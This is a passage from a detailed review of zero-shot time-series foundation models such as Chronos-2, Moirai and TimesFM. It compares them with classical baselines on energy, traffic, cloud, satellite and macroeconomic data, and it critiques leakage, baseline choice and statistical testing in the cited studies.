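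In the hold-out the leads ranged from 0.73 to 1.33 points, but Nicolaysen reports all six comparisons as "not determined". Before the test, Nicolaysen had calculated that 14 starting dates would give an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 2.99 points, and had decided to draw no conclusion from a smaller one. That limit depends on how much the gap between the two baselines varied in 2025. The gaps between foundation models and baselines varied less, and using them instead would lower the limit to between about 1.9 and 2.5 points, which is still above all six leads. Four of the six differences have p-values below 0.05, but the 14 forecasts overlap and cover only 17 days, so they amount to about four separate test periods.

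The hold-out data also have gaps. In one Norwegian zone, carbon intensity was missing for more than half the hours. The software filled the gaps with interpolated or repeated values, which then counted as actual outcomes. In another zone, the series stayed at 24 grams throughout, so every method except LightGBM had zero error. On the six zones without filled hours, the leads were slightly larger, at 0.98 to 1.66 points.

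If the models had memorised 2025, their leads over the baselines should have shrunk in the hold-out. In percentage points, the leads changed too little to suggest leakage. As a share of the baseline's error, they shrank from 15% to 9% for Chronos-2 against seasonal ARIMA and from 18% to 14% for the larger Timestral. Memorisation may not be the cause, though, because the baselines had more recent training data in October 2026, ending only a year earlier, and 17 autumn days may differ from a whole year.

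The foundation models' 80% intervals contained 81% to 84% of the hold-out outcomes, much better coverage than on the Danish data. The flat zone probably helped, since almost any interval around 24 grams would contain all of its values. The foundation models' CRPS was 21% to 24% lower than that of seasonal ARIMA, whose intervals had similar coverage.

### Satellite telemetry

*Beyond Earthbound Benchmarks* describes a zero-shot test of four foundation models on satellite telemetry, the stream of readings that a spacecraft sends to its controllers. The models were Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and the less familiar Credence. The data came from the *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024), a fault-detection dataset of real readings from three missions.

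Most of the four models beat seasonal naive. Chronos-2 had the best MASE and Credence the best CRPS. At lower sampling frequencies, CRPS improved but MASE became much worse. This could be partly because MASE is scaled by the error of a naive forecast, which changes with the sampling frequency.

Spacecraft readings have little in common with the web traffic, energy and sales data that make up most pretraining corpora, so the result is a good sign for generalisation. However, the telemetry was public before Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 appeared, so the test is not a temporal hold-out. Seasonal naive is also a weak baseline for mission controllers, who could train a model on years of readings from their own spacecraft.

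### Romanian traffic and Polish electricity

In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) tested six foundation models on share prices and two recently collected datasets. One dataset has vehicle counts from a road junction in Iași, Romania, taken every second for about two hours, and the other has Poland's hourly electricity load over 17 months in 2024 and 2025. They compared the models with an ARIMA model with fixed settings, the average of the context, a random walk with drift, and a very small neural network trained on the values just before each forecast. They scored forecasts by a symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value.

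For traffic ten seconds ahead, TimesFM and Chronos-2 had errors of 17%, compared with 22% for ARIMA and 32% for the context average. Over half an hour, Chronos-2's error was 28%, compared with just over 35% for the context average and above 65% for ARIMA. However, the dataset is only long enough for two half-hour test windows.

On Polish load over 12 hours, Chronos-2, TiRex and Sundial had errors of about 3.9%, while ARIMA had 14% and the context average 13%. Over four weeks, Chronos-2 had 6.4% and ARIMA 19%. These gaps are not decisive, because ARIMA did no better than a flat average on such a regular series and so was probably ignoring the daily cycle. Michael and colleagues did not include seasonal naive, which would have used that cycle without any training.

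Accurate median forecasts did not guarantee good prediction intervals. On the half-hour traffic forecasts, TimesFM's 80% intervals contained only about 7% of outcomes. Coverage for Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within six percentage points of 80% at every traffic horizon. On Polish load, Sundial's 80% intervals contained only about 35% of outcomes.

### Cloud requests, where seasonal naive won

Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, using data from Huawei's cloud service. Their 50 series record the number of requests to run programs in four regions of China, at five-minute intervals over 30 days. They compared six foundation models with a seasonal naive forecast, which repeated the last day, and with a linear model refitted every 200 steps. The table gives the MASE for forecasts of 96 steps,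 or eight hours.

| Method | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.875 | 1.398 | 1.179 | 1.299 |
| Linear model | 1.994 | 1.550 | 1.153 | 1.578 |
| VisionTS | 1.966 | 1.711 | 1.431 | 1.424 |
| TTM | 2.275 | 2.396 | 1.943 | 2.369 |
| Moirai, small | 2.656 | 3.642 | 2.682 | 2.605 |
| Chronos, tiny | 5.622 | 4.342 | 2.806 | 2.852 |
| TimesFM | 5.754 | 5.057 | 3.466 | 2.667 |
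| Mamba4Cast | 5.618 | 6.718 | 3.994 | 3.917 |

Seasonal naive beat all six foundation models in every region, at this horizon and at the other two, 30 and 336 steps. VisionTS, which is built on a network pretrained on photographs, came closest because it nearly copied seasonal naive. In the first region, the median correlation between the two models' forecasts was 0.9992. Moirai could be erratic. In one example it gave a reasonable forecast, then a chaotic one five minutes later, then a reasonable one again, although the context had barely changed.

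The foundation models had an important disadvantage in this test because their context of 520 values covered only 43 hours, less than two daily cycles. Toner and colleagues set seasonal naive's season to 288 steps, or one day, whereas most of the models had to infer the daily cycle from a pattern that had not yet repeated in full. The researchers also left out highly random series, which is reasonable for a forecasting test but favours a method that repeats yesterday's values. They used early models, including the smallest Chronos. Chronos-2 could take in 28 days of the same data, so its results might be very different.

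### Why the verdicts differ

The number of cycles in the context probably explains much of the contrast. The Nordic models had more than 300 daily cycles and 48 full weeks to learn from. When Michael and colleagues forecast Polish load one day ahead, lengthening the context from 120 hours (less than a week) to 624 hours (almost four weeks) cut Chronos-2's error from 6.7% to 4.4%. More history does not always help, though. On the traffic counts, TimesFM's error fell from 36% with three minutes of context to 21% with 21 minutes, then rose slightly to 22.5% with 41 minutes.

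A mismatch with the training data is another possible cause. Karaouli and colleagues gave this explanation for the weak forecasts of one home's electricity use, and Toner and colleagues state that none of the six models they tested had been trained on cloud demand. But satellite telemetry is at least as unusual, and most models tested on it beat seasonal naive.

The choice of baseline affects how far a pretrained model leads, and sometimes whether it leads at all. Nicolaysen also ran a seasonal naive forecast that repeated the same hour a week earlier. Its average error in 2025 was 9.12%, so the larger Timestral's error was 32% lower than seasonal naive's but only 15% lower than LightGBM's. LightGBM is the more complex baseline, but it did worse than seasonal naive in two of the nine zones. On the cloud data, VisionTS would have looked impressive if compared only with other foundation models,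 but repeating the previous day was better.

None of these tests included the best specialised competitor. For carbon intensity, Nicolaysen describes CarbonCast, which also forecasts up to 96 hours ahead. It extends a method that uses weather forecasts to predict the output of each energy source separately. Wind power depends on weather that can't be inferred from past carbon intensity, so such a system could well beat Chronos-2 and Timestral. The published version treats Sweden as a single region and does not cover Norway, so nobody could simply add it to the comparison. The Nordic results are good evidence that foundation models beat ordinary models given similar information, but they don't show how foundation models would do against a model given more.

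### A live benchmark with different joining dates

The Nordic hold-out is now public, so it cannot test later models in the same way. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a live benchmark that, like TS-Arena, collects forecasts before the outcomes exist. It draws on 15 public sources, including river gauges, weather stations and bitcoin prices. The system sends each model the recent history of a series, stores the forecast and scores it once the outcomes arrive.

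The system scores a model only on forecasts made after it joins. Otherwise, a developer who joined in September could get credit for predicting the previous summer when its outcomes were already in the model's training data or had guided the choice between versions. The system also removes from the context any value that its source had not yet published when the forecast was due. These rules prevent direct and indirect leakage from the test period, but a model may still be familiar with the domain.

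Different joining dates create another problem, because a model that joins in a calm month has an easier record than one that has been through a volatile one. Wen and colleagues therefore offer rankings over fixed daily, weekly and monthly periods, and a longer-term ranking that compares models in pairs. Each pair is compared only on the tasks that both models forecast. On each task, a model earns half a point for the lower squared error and half for the lower CRPS, with ties split equally. Model $i$'s win rate against model $j$ is

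$$W_{ij}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\frac{1}{|R_d|}\sum_{r\in R_d}s_{ijr},$$

where $D$ is the set of datasets they share, $R_d$ is the set of shared tasks in dataset $d$, and $s_{ijr}$ is the number of points model $i$ earns on task $r$. Averaging within each dataset first stops a series with new tasks every hour from outweighing one with new tasks every day. A pair counts only once it shares at least 30 tasks from five datasets over seven days. A model's overall score is its average win rate, so one that wins 62%, 55% and 58% of the points against three opponents scores 58.3%. The score ignores the size of each win, and a disastrous forecast costs no more than a narrow loss.

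The first results, for June 2026, cover eight foundation models and four classical methods on the ten datasets with complete data. The sample is small because each dataset follows a single series, such as one buoy or one Wikipedia article, and two record the temperature in Shanghai. Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 each had a lower root mean squared error than all four classical methods on eight of the ten datasets. ARIMA beat all three on the other two, which record wave height and the temperature at San Francisco airport.

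Wen and colleagues instead emphasise how the models ranked by CRPS. Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 came first and second, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, which do well on the older leaderboards, were at the bottom among the foundation models. The researchers conclude that static benchmarks do not measure how well models cope with changing data.

Their detailed figures cast doubt on this reversal. On bitcoin prices, Chronos-2's CRPS is 0.112, 14 times Moirai-2.0's 0.008, but the two models' percentage errors are almost the same, at 1.0% and 0.8%. A similar gap in CRPS separates five of the foundation models from the other three and all the classical methods, which suggests that the two groups' scores are on different scales.

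The groups may also have been tested on different tasks. Wen and colleagues measured how much each method's squared error varied over time. At San Francisco airport, this variation is between 25 and 28 for Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and the four classical methods, but below 4 for the other five models. An episode that raised the errors of seven such different methods, including seasonal naive, should also have raised those of the other five if they had forecast it.

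The pairwise ranking, which uses only shared tasks, shows no such reversal. In the latest snapshot that Wen and colleagues report, Chronos-2 leads with a score of 0.671, followed by TiRex with 0.668 and TimesFM-2.5 with 0.609. They found the same top three, in the same order, on the static leaderboards. Chronos-2 also leads the pairwise ranking when only CRPS counts towards the points. However, first place moved between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS over four consecutive weekly rankings.

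## New Zealand GDP, one quarter ahead

The power grids, road junctions and cloud services in these newer tests produce a value at least every hour. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, usually comes out once a quarter, so 25 years of history give only about 100 values. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT on New Zealand GDP. Moirai's average error was about a third that of a forecast that repeats the last value. That would be an unusually large improvement for a GDP forecast, and the paper doesn't explain it well enough.

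The study covers national GDP and three sectors: services, goods-producing industries, and primary industries such as farming. The data run from the third quarter of 1999 to the third quarter of 2024. The foundation models are three sizes of the original Chronos, three sizes of Moirai-1.1, and TimeGPT-1. Each receives only the past values of the series it forecasts. The baselines are automatic ARIMA and persistence, which repeats the last value.

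All the methods use an expanding window. Each method forecasts one quarter from all the earlier ones, then adds the actual figure to its context and forecasts the next. The "multiple horizons" in the main table's title are periods of history, such as the Covid years. Every forecast is for one quarter ahead, so the study provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

### Annual growth, measured every quarter

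The series record the percentage change from the same quarter a year earlier,

$$g_t=100\left(\frac{Y_t}{Y_{t-4}}-1\right)\approx q_t+q_{t-1}+q_{t-2}+q_{t-3},$$

where $Y_t$ is output in quarter $t$ and $q_t$ is the percentage change from the quarter before. Suppose output grew by 1%, 0%, 1% and 1% over the last four quarters, which makes annual growth about 3%. If output grows by 0.5% in the next quarter, the oldest 1% drops out of the sum and annual growth falls to about 2.5%. In general,

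$$g_{t+1}-g_t\approx q_{t+1}-q_{t-3}.$$

Persistence forecasts no change, so this difference is its error. The new quarter's growth is not yet known, but a method with enough history can allow for the old quarter that drops out. If quarterly growth were completely unpredictable, each quarter would contribute half of persistence's mean squared error, so such a method would have a root mean squared error (RMSE) of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of persistence's. A method can therefore have an RMSE up to 29% lower than persistence's without any insight into the economy.

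### Errors before, during and after Covid

The table gives the mean absolute error for national GDP, in percentage points of annual growth.

| Method | 1999–2024 | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.44 | 0.41 | 6.42 | 0.85 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.49 | 0.39 | 6.68 | 1.66 |
| TimeGPT-1 | 1.49 | 0.41 | 5.57 | 2.46 |
| Chronos, small | 1.22 | 0.40 | 4.70 | 0.94 |
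| Chronos, base | 1.23 | 0.41 | 4.53 | 0.92 |
| Chronos, large | 1.38 | 0.33 | 6.00 | 0.87 |
| Moirai, small | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.44 | 0.52 |
| Moirai, base | 0.48 | 0.23 | 2.06 | 0.52 |
| Moirai, large | 0.52 | 0.15 | 2.54 | 0.43 |

The Covid years make up about an eighth of the quarters but account for roughly nine-tenths of persistence's total squared error. Chronos gained most of its advantage over persistence in those years. Before Covid, only the large version of Chronos was clearly better than persistence, and afterwards all three versions were slightly worse.

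Over the full sample, the RMSEs of Chronos small and base were 75% and 73% of the persistence forecast's. These figures are close to the 71% that the arithmetic of annual growth alone could produce, so the results are believable but need not reflect any skill at predicting the economy.

Chronos and Moirai recovered from the pandemic shock faster than ARIMA, whose forecasts remained poor afterwards. This supports Jetwiriyanon and colleagues' conclusion that foundation models recover from shocks faster than classical ones. However, Chronos did not recover faster than persistence, and TimeGPT's error in 2023 and 2024 was almost three times that of persistence.

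They also recommend the base version of Moirai over the large one for turbulent periods. They drew 200 random stretches of the sample and found that the large model's error rose faster than the base model's as growth became more volatile. But all 200 stretches come from the same hundred or so quarters, so the volatile ones share the same few Covid forecasts, and the finding could depend on one or two large forecast errors.

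### The Diebold–Mariano test

One method can have a lower average error than another because of luck in a few quarters. The Diebold–Mariano test checks for this by comparing the two methods' losses quarter by quarter, where the loss $L$ is usually the squared or absolute error:

$$d_t=L(e_{1,t})-L(e_{2,t}),\qquad \text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/T}}.$$

Here $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ are the two methods' errors in quarter $t$, $\bar d$ is the average of the $T$ differences in loss, and $\hat V$ is their variance. Forecasts more than one step ahead need extra terms in $\hat V$, because their errors overlap. If the two methods are equally accurate in the long run, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 gives a p-value below 0.05.

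When a few quarters decide the comparison, even a very large lead produces only a moderate p-value. Suppose two methods have equal errors in 96 of 100 quarters, and one has a squared error 200 lower in each of the other four. The average difference is 8 and the standard deviation of the differences is 39.2, so the test statistic is 8 divided by the standard error of 3.92, or 2.04, with a p-value of 0.04. If the gain in those four quarters were 2 instead of 200, the average and the standard deviation would both be 100 times smaller, and the statistic would still be 2.04.

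Over the full sample, Moirai's error in forecasting New Zealand's GDP is only about a third as large as that of a persistence forecast, but the p-values for the comparison range from 0.037 to 0.061.

Chronos's lead is much smaller, and its p-values range from 0.11 to 0.23 against persistence and from 0.07 to 0.93 against ARIMA. None of its 24 p-values for national GDP, across all four periods, is below 0.05. The national figures therefore give little support for the claim that Chronos outperforms classical methods, although the Covid quarters make any real gain hard to detect.

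Chronos significantly beat persistence on primary industries over the full sample, with errors of 2.70 to 2.78 against 3.02. These are the only significant results for Chronos in the study. ARIMA had a lower error, at 2.39. TimeGPT had the highest error of any method on the same series, at 3.32, and was significantly worse than ARIMA (p = 0.001).

### The Reserve Bank's nowcasts

Jetwiriyanon and colleagues also compared the base version of Moirai with two models from the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, the country's central bank. One, LSBoost, combines many small decision trees. The other, a factor model, condenses hundreds of indicators into a few shared patterns. The central bank models' forecasts come from *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning algorithms*, by Richardson, van Florenstein Mulder and Vehbi, who used around 600 predictors. A nowcast estimates growth in a quarter that has no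 GDP figure yet.

According to an earlier version, *Nowcasting New Zealand GDP Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), the Bank saved its data for the fourth quarter of 2014 around 20 February 2015, and the GDP figure came out on 19 March. By February, the Bank had almost all the main indicators for the quarter, including business surveys, prices and card spending. Moirai had only GDP growth up to the third quarter. Both were forecasting the fourth quarter, but the Bank's models had much more recent information.

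The comparison covers 2009 to early 2019 and uses quarter-on-quarter rather than annual growth. Moirai's RMSE was 0.27 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for the Bank's LSBoost model and 0.63 for its factor model. The paper concludes that Moirai performs on par with the Bank's models because the differences are not statistically significant. However, the published p-values (0.001 for Moirai, 0.24 for LSBoost and 0.49 for the factor model) each compare one model with ARIMA, and the paper reports no test of Moirai against either of the Bank's models. It also says the Bank's models keep a narrow statistical edge, which contradicts its error figures.

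The methods also used different data. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues took the whole history of GDP from the release for the last quarter of 2024, which included years of revisions, while the Bank's models used the figures available at the time. If they scored the Bank's nowcasts against the revised figures, they put the Bank at a disadvantage. They warn that such a mismatch can mean that methods forecast different targets. Revisions cannot explain Moirai's lead over persistence, though, since both used the same revised series.

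The Bank's earlier results suggest what size of improvement is normal. In the 2018 version, the best machine-learning model had an RMSE of 0.445, 18% lower than the 0.543 of a simple autoregression. Moirai's RMSE of 0.27 is 50% lower than the autoregression's, even though Moirai used no indicators. The periods the two studies cover differ by a year, and the studies use different releases of GDP, but those differences seem far too small to explain the gap.

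Richardson and colleagues also advised caution about Diebold–Mariano tests on their sample of 37 quarters. In the New Zealand study, the p-values for the Covid years come from only 12 quarters and those for the period afterwards from seven.

### Uncertainty scores without a spread

According to the abstract of Jetwiriyanon and colleagues' paper, the foundation models have "well-behaved uncertainty estimates". After a reviewer asked for evidence, the researchers added a table of CRPS to the published version. CRPS should score the whole forecast distribution, but for each of the nine methods, the average CRPS is within 0.01 of the mean absolute error. For the base version of Moirai, both are 0.48.

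The CRPS equals the absolute error when a forecast is a single number. For well-calibrated normal forecasts, the CRPS would be about 30% lower than the mean absolute error. The new table therefore seems to score only point forecasts. The study also reports no coverage, so it provides no evidence about the quality of the models' prediction intervals.

### Moirai's unexplained lead

Across the four series and three model sizes, Moirai's mean absolute error over the full sample is between 28% and 44% of that of the persistence forecast, while Chronos's is between 83% and 96%. Most of Moirai's advantage remains when the 12 Covid quarters are excluded. The published averages then imply an error on national GDP of about 0.26 for the base version of Moirai and 0.76 for persistence, a ratio of about a third.

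The base version's RMSE for annual growth is 34% of persistence's. To match that, a forecaster would have to predict about 77% of the variance in the next quarter's growth, assuming that growth in one quarter is unrelated to growth four quarters earlier. The nowcasting figures lead to a similar estimate, since an RMSE 50% below the autoregression's means a squared error about 75% lower.

Jetwiriyanon and colleagues attribute Moirai's success to its architecture and its pretraining on millions of varied series. Chronos also had a large, varied corpus and received the same past values, so this explanation is incomplete without a reason why Moirai gained so much more.

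The researchers also accept that the models' training data may have included the test series. Salesforce AI Research (2024) released the Moirai-1.1 weights in June 2024, after nearly all of the test quarters. But memorisation is not a convincing explanation either. The small Moirai model showed no sign of memorising the rainfall records that Yang and colleagues planted, yet it did almost as well as the larger ones in the New Zealand study. Any GDP figures in its training data would also predate some of the revisions.

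A bug in the test code could produce the same pattern. If the value to be forecast, or something calculated from it, had entered Moirai's context, all three model sizes would have improved on all four series. Chronos would have been unaffected if it ran from a separate script. There is no direct evidence of such a bug. Moirai's forecast errors are well above zero, so it was not simply copying the value to be forecast.

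The individual forecasts could help settle the question, and the paper names a public code repository. The second quarter of 2020 would be a good quarter to check first, because GDP figures up to March could not have shown how much the lockdown would reduce output. The published averages for the Covid years imply that the base version of Moirai never had an error of more than about 8.5 percentage points in that period. If annual growth fell by much more than that in the second quarter, Moirai must have forecast part of the fall.

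Nobody appears to have published a replication or a correction, and the reviewers did not question the size of Moirai's lead in their published comments. The cause of the lead is still unknown. Until someone reproduces the result or finds a similar lead on other countries' data, Moirai's scores are poor evidence that foundation models can forecast GDP.

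## Macroeconomic series over months and years

Changes in interest rates can take a year or more to affect prices, so central banks need forecasts that extend well beyond the single quarter of the New Zealand study. Such forecasts are hard to make and test. A US monthly series that began in January 1960 had fewer than 800 values by mid-2026, about as many as five weeks of hourly data, and covered only nine recessions. Twelve-month forecasts that start in consecutive months overlap by 11 months, so 25 years of them provide only about 25 separate tests.

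Adding more series helps less than one might expect, because a recession reduces output, jobs and sales at the same time. A new central bank policy or a pandemic can also make decades of older data a poor guide to the next year. The latest figures usually matter most to a forecast but are the least reliable, because statistical agencies are still revising them.

### Vintages and the flattering effect of revised data

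US agencies publish a first estimate of GDP growth within weeks of the end of a quarter and revise it as fuller information arrives. The growth figure for a quarter can therefore differ between vintages, which are copies of a dataset as it stood on different dates. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites research that puts the average size of these revisions at more than one percentage point of annualised growth.

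A backtest runs a forecasting method on past dates to see how well it would have done. If the researcher uses today's figures, the method receives better information than anyone had at the time. Suppose half of any deviation of growth from its average carries over to the next quarter,

$$y_{t+1}=0.5\,y_t+\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $y_t$ is the deviation in quarter $t$ and the shocks $\varepsilon$ have a standard deviation of one percentage point. With the final figure for $y_t$, a forecast of $0.5\,y_t$ has an RMSE of 1. A forecaster who always predicts average growth has an RMSE of $1/\sqrt{1-0.5^2}=1.15$, so the formula seems to lead by 13%.

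At the time, the forecaster had only the first estimate. Suppose it differs from the final figure by a random error, also with a standard deviation of one point. Half of that error enters the forecast, raising the RMSE to $\sqrt{1+0.25}=1.12$. The constant forecast does not use the latest figure, so its RMSE is unchanged and the formula's lead shrinks to 3%. Revised data therefore favour methods that rely heavily on recent values. Carriero and colleagues cite a real case in which economic data predicted bond returns much less well once researchers used the figures available at the time.

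Using data vintages, the figures as they stood on a past date, only partly keeps later information out of a pretrained model's forecasts. Giving Chronos-2 the early 2008 vintage keeps later revisions out of its context, but the model may have been trained on data from the crash that followed.

### Five early models on 120 US series

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, first asked whether pretrained models could compete with economists' usual methods. Despite its title, the paper (which first appeared in 2024) tests time-series models: Moirai, TimesFM, Lag-Llama, TimeGPT and TTM, a very small model from IBM. The data are 120 monthly series from FRED-MD, a standard US collection covering output, jobs, prices, interest rates and share prices. Starting at the end of 1984, each method made new forecasts every month for 1 to 12 months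 ahead.

The benchmark was a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), which forecasts each value as a constant plus a fixed share of the previous value. The main competitors also use other series. A vector autoregression forecasts every series from the recent values of all of them. With 120 series and six months of past values, it has 120 × 120 × 6 = 86,400 coefficients, but the first 25 years of data contain only 36,000 numbers. The Bayesian version, or BVAR, addresses this by pulling the coefficients towards simple starting values unless the data clearly support different ones. The factor model is an ordinary autoregression plus a single pattern shared by all the series.

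The table gives each method's RMSE divided by the AR(1)'s, for forecasts of 1985 to 2019. The first four columns of figures are medians over the series, and the last is the worst result for any series at any of these horizons.

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.16 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.18 |
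| Moirai, large | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 1.001 | 1.44 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.63 |
| TTM | 1.044 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 1.002 | 2.96 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.015 | 0.997 | 1.002 | 1.009 | 7.27 |
| TimeGPT | 1.077 | 1.044 | 1.025 | 1.063 | 1.53 |

Carriero and colleagues conclude that Moirai and TimesFM consistently beat the AR(1), but the median results support this only for forecasts three and six months ahead. At one year ahead, no method in the table had a median improvement over the AR(1) of more than 0.1%.

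The econometric models had their clearest advantage one month ahead. The factor model beat the AR(1) on 14 of 19 headline series, while TimesFM beat it on six and Moirai on five. Six months ahead, Moirai did best, beating the AR(1) on 13. The econometric models' worst error was 18% above the AR(1)'s, while TimesFM's was 63% above it and Lag-Llama's was more than seven times the AR(1)'s.

TimesFM's best result shows why such tests are hard to interpret. Its error on housing starts 12 months ahead was 52% lower than the AR(1)'s, because it forecast the slump around the 2007 financial crisis almost perfectly. The BVAR and the factor model did slightly worse than the AR(1) on the same series. But TimesFM's training data covered the crisis years and included series from the M4 competition, some of them macroeconomic. Carriero and colleagues warn that the model may in some sense have had advance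 information about the change. On the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, TimesFM's 12-month error was 15% higher than the AR(1)'s, and the researchers describe whole stretches of its forecasts as "hallucination".

Moirai, Lag-Llama and TTM had been trained on the Monash archive, which contains much of FRED-MD. This leakage could only have helped them, so it cannot explain why they did not outperform the econometric models.

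### A model retrained for every vintage

The same three economists then built a model, MACROCAST, that could not have been trained on data from the periods it forecasts. It has about a million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, and uses the architecture of TempoPFN, which Moroshan and colleagues had trained on generated series alone. MACROCAST's first stage of training also uses generated series, about ten million of them, and takes just over a day on one graphics processor.

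The second stage adapts the model to economic data, and Carriero and colleagues repeat it for every monthly vintage of FRED-MD. They fit a factor model, several BVARs and a simple autoregression for each series to the data as published that month. They then use each fitted model to simulate 400-month histories of the whole economy. The factor model reproduces how series move together, the BVARs how some series lead others, and the autoregressions how persistent each series is. They create further histories by cutting the vintage itself into blocks of two to eight years and joining them in random order. The network trains on random 20-year excerpts from these histories, forecasting the end of each from the beginning.

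The 2,100 histories for each vintage include 900 made by reshuffling real data, although the paper's abstract mentions only simulated ones. All the real values were public at the time, so using them is not leakage. The simulations are useful because a single vintage contains only one history of a few hundred months, which is far too little to train a network. Training takes nine minutes and the whole procedure takes less than 45, so it is practical to train a new model each month.

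The test covers 123 series and every data vintage from August 1999 to December 2024. Forecasts run from the current month (horizon zero), whose figure is not yet published, to 12 months ahead. Carriero and colleagues score each forecast against the figure available about six months after the month being forecast, and leave out forecasts for January to June 2020. They ran Chronos-2 and the small version of Moirai-2.0 zero-shot. The table again gives the median ratio of each model's RMSE to the AR(1)'s.

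| Method | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Moirai-2.0, small | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| BVAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.019 | 1.029 |

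Chronos-2's typical error is about 5% lower than the AR(1)'s for the current month but only 0.4% lower a year ahead. Moirai-2.0 has no advantage over the AR(1) at horizons of three months or more. MACROCAST matches or slightly outperforms Chronos-2 at every horizon except the current month, so a model without leakage can match a much larger one.

MACROCAST's gains are small but widespread. It beat the AR(1) on about 86% of series one month ahead and 75% a year ahead, while the BVAR beat the AR(1) on 53% and 17%. One month ahead, MACROCAST's error was more than 10% above the AR(1)'s on only about 1% of series.

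Housing is again the exception. On the typical housing series, Chronos-2's lead over the AR(1) grew from 12% at one month to 24% at 12 months. At 12 months, Moirai-2.0 led the AR(1) by 21% and MACROCAST by 8%, while the BVAR and the factor model were slightly behind it. Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0 may have learned from other data how slowly housing booms and slumps unfold, or they may have trained on records of this slump. MACROCAST's lead is evidence that some of the gain is possible without training on such records. But MACROCAST is also far smaller than Chronos-2, so comparing the two does not establish where the rest of the gain comes from.

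Results on other series were mixed. MACROCAST's error in forecasting the number of people in work was 25% lower than the AR(1)'s one month ahead and 10% lower a year ahead. No model reliably beat the AR(1) on share prices.

MACROCAST's lead came mostly from the 2001 recession and the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. In the calm years between downturns, the AR(1) was hard to beat. On the Federal Reserve's policy rate, MACROCAST did much better during the cuts of 2008 and 2009, then much worse during the rises of 2022 and 2023. The test has about 300 starting dates, but the evidence that MACROCAST helps when the economy turns comes largely from two recessions.

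### BISTRO, a Moirai fine-tuned for central banks

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, built BISTRO by fine-tuning an existing model, Moirai, on the bank's own collection of 4,925 series from 63 economies. In *Introducing BISTRO*, Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report that the original Moirai forecast economic series poorly and made little use of the additional inputs they gave it. They attribute this to its pretraining corpus, in which economic and financial data made up roughly 0.1% of the values. Training the same network from scratch on the BIS collection gave weaker results than fine-tuning, so the general pretraining still helped.

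The paper tests BISTRO on inflation, unemployment and GDP growth in 1995, 2005, 2015 and the period from 2023. The horizons are 1, 3, 6 and 12 months for inflation and unemployment, and one to four quarters for GDP. The table compares BISTRO's RMSE with that of an AR(1) fitted once for each test period. The figures in the paper's summary table are labelled medians, but they closely match the averages over countries in the detailed results.

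| Series | Model | 1 month or 1 quarter | 3 months or 2 quarters | 6 months or 3 quarters | 12 months or 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | BISTRO | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Inflation | Moirai | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.69 |
| Unemployment | BISTRO | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| Unemployment | Moirai | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.57 |
| GDP growth | BISTRO | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.44 |
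| GDP growth | Moirai | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 2.12 |

BISTRO forecast unemployment and GDP much more accurately than Moirai at every horizon, and more accurately than the AR(1) at all but the longest. Its inflation forecasts for one month ahead were less accurate than those of both other models. Moirai's error on annual GDP growth one quarter ahead was a third higher than the AR(1)'s, which makes Moirai's apparent success on New Zealand GDP even harder to explain.

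A few countries distort the 12-month averages. Moirai's error on Italian inflation was more than nine times the AR(1)'s, and BISTRO's on Swedish inflation was almost four times. These ratios may be so extreme because a one-year test period allows very few 12-month forecasts. In the typical country, BISTRO was roughly as good as the AR(1) a year ahead, and Moirai was clearly worse. BISTRO's median error relative to the AR(1)'s was 0.94 for inflation and about 1.00 for unemployment, compared with 1.20 and about 1.42 for Moirai.

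This is weaker evidence than the MACROCAST test because of how Koyuncu and colleagues split the data. They describe the training data as everything from 1984 to 2024 except the test years. A model tested on 1995 would therefore have trained on 1996, and the price level in January 1996 shows how much prices rose during 1995. Elsewhere the paper describes an expanding sample, which would normally exclude later years. The period from 2023 is the cleanest of the four test periods because the training data contained nothing after it began, but the published results average it with the others. The researchers also ignore data revisions, which they argue matter mainly for GDP, where BISTRO has its largest advantage over Moirai.

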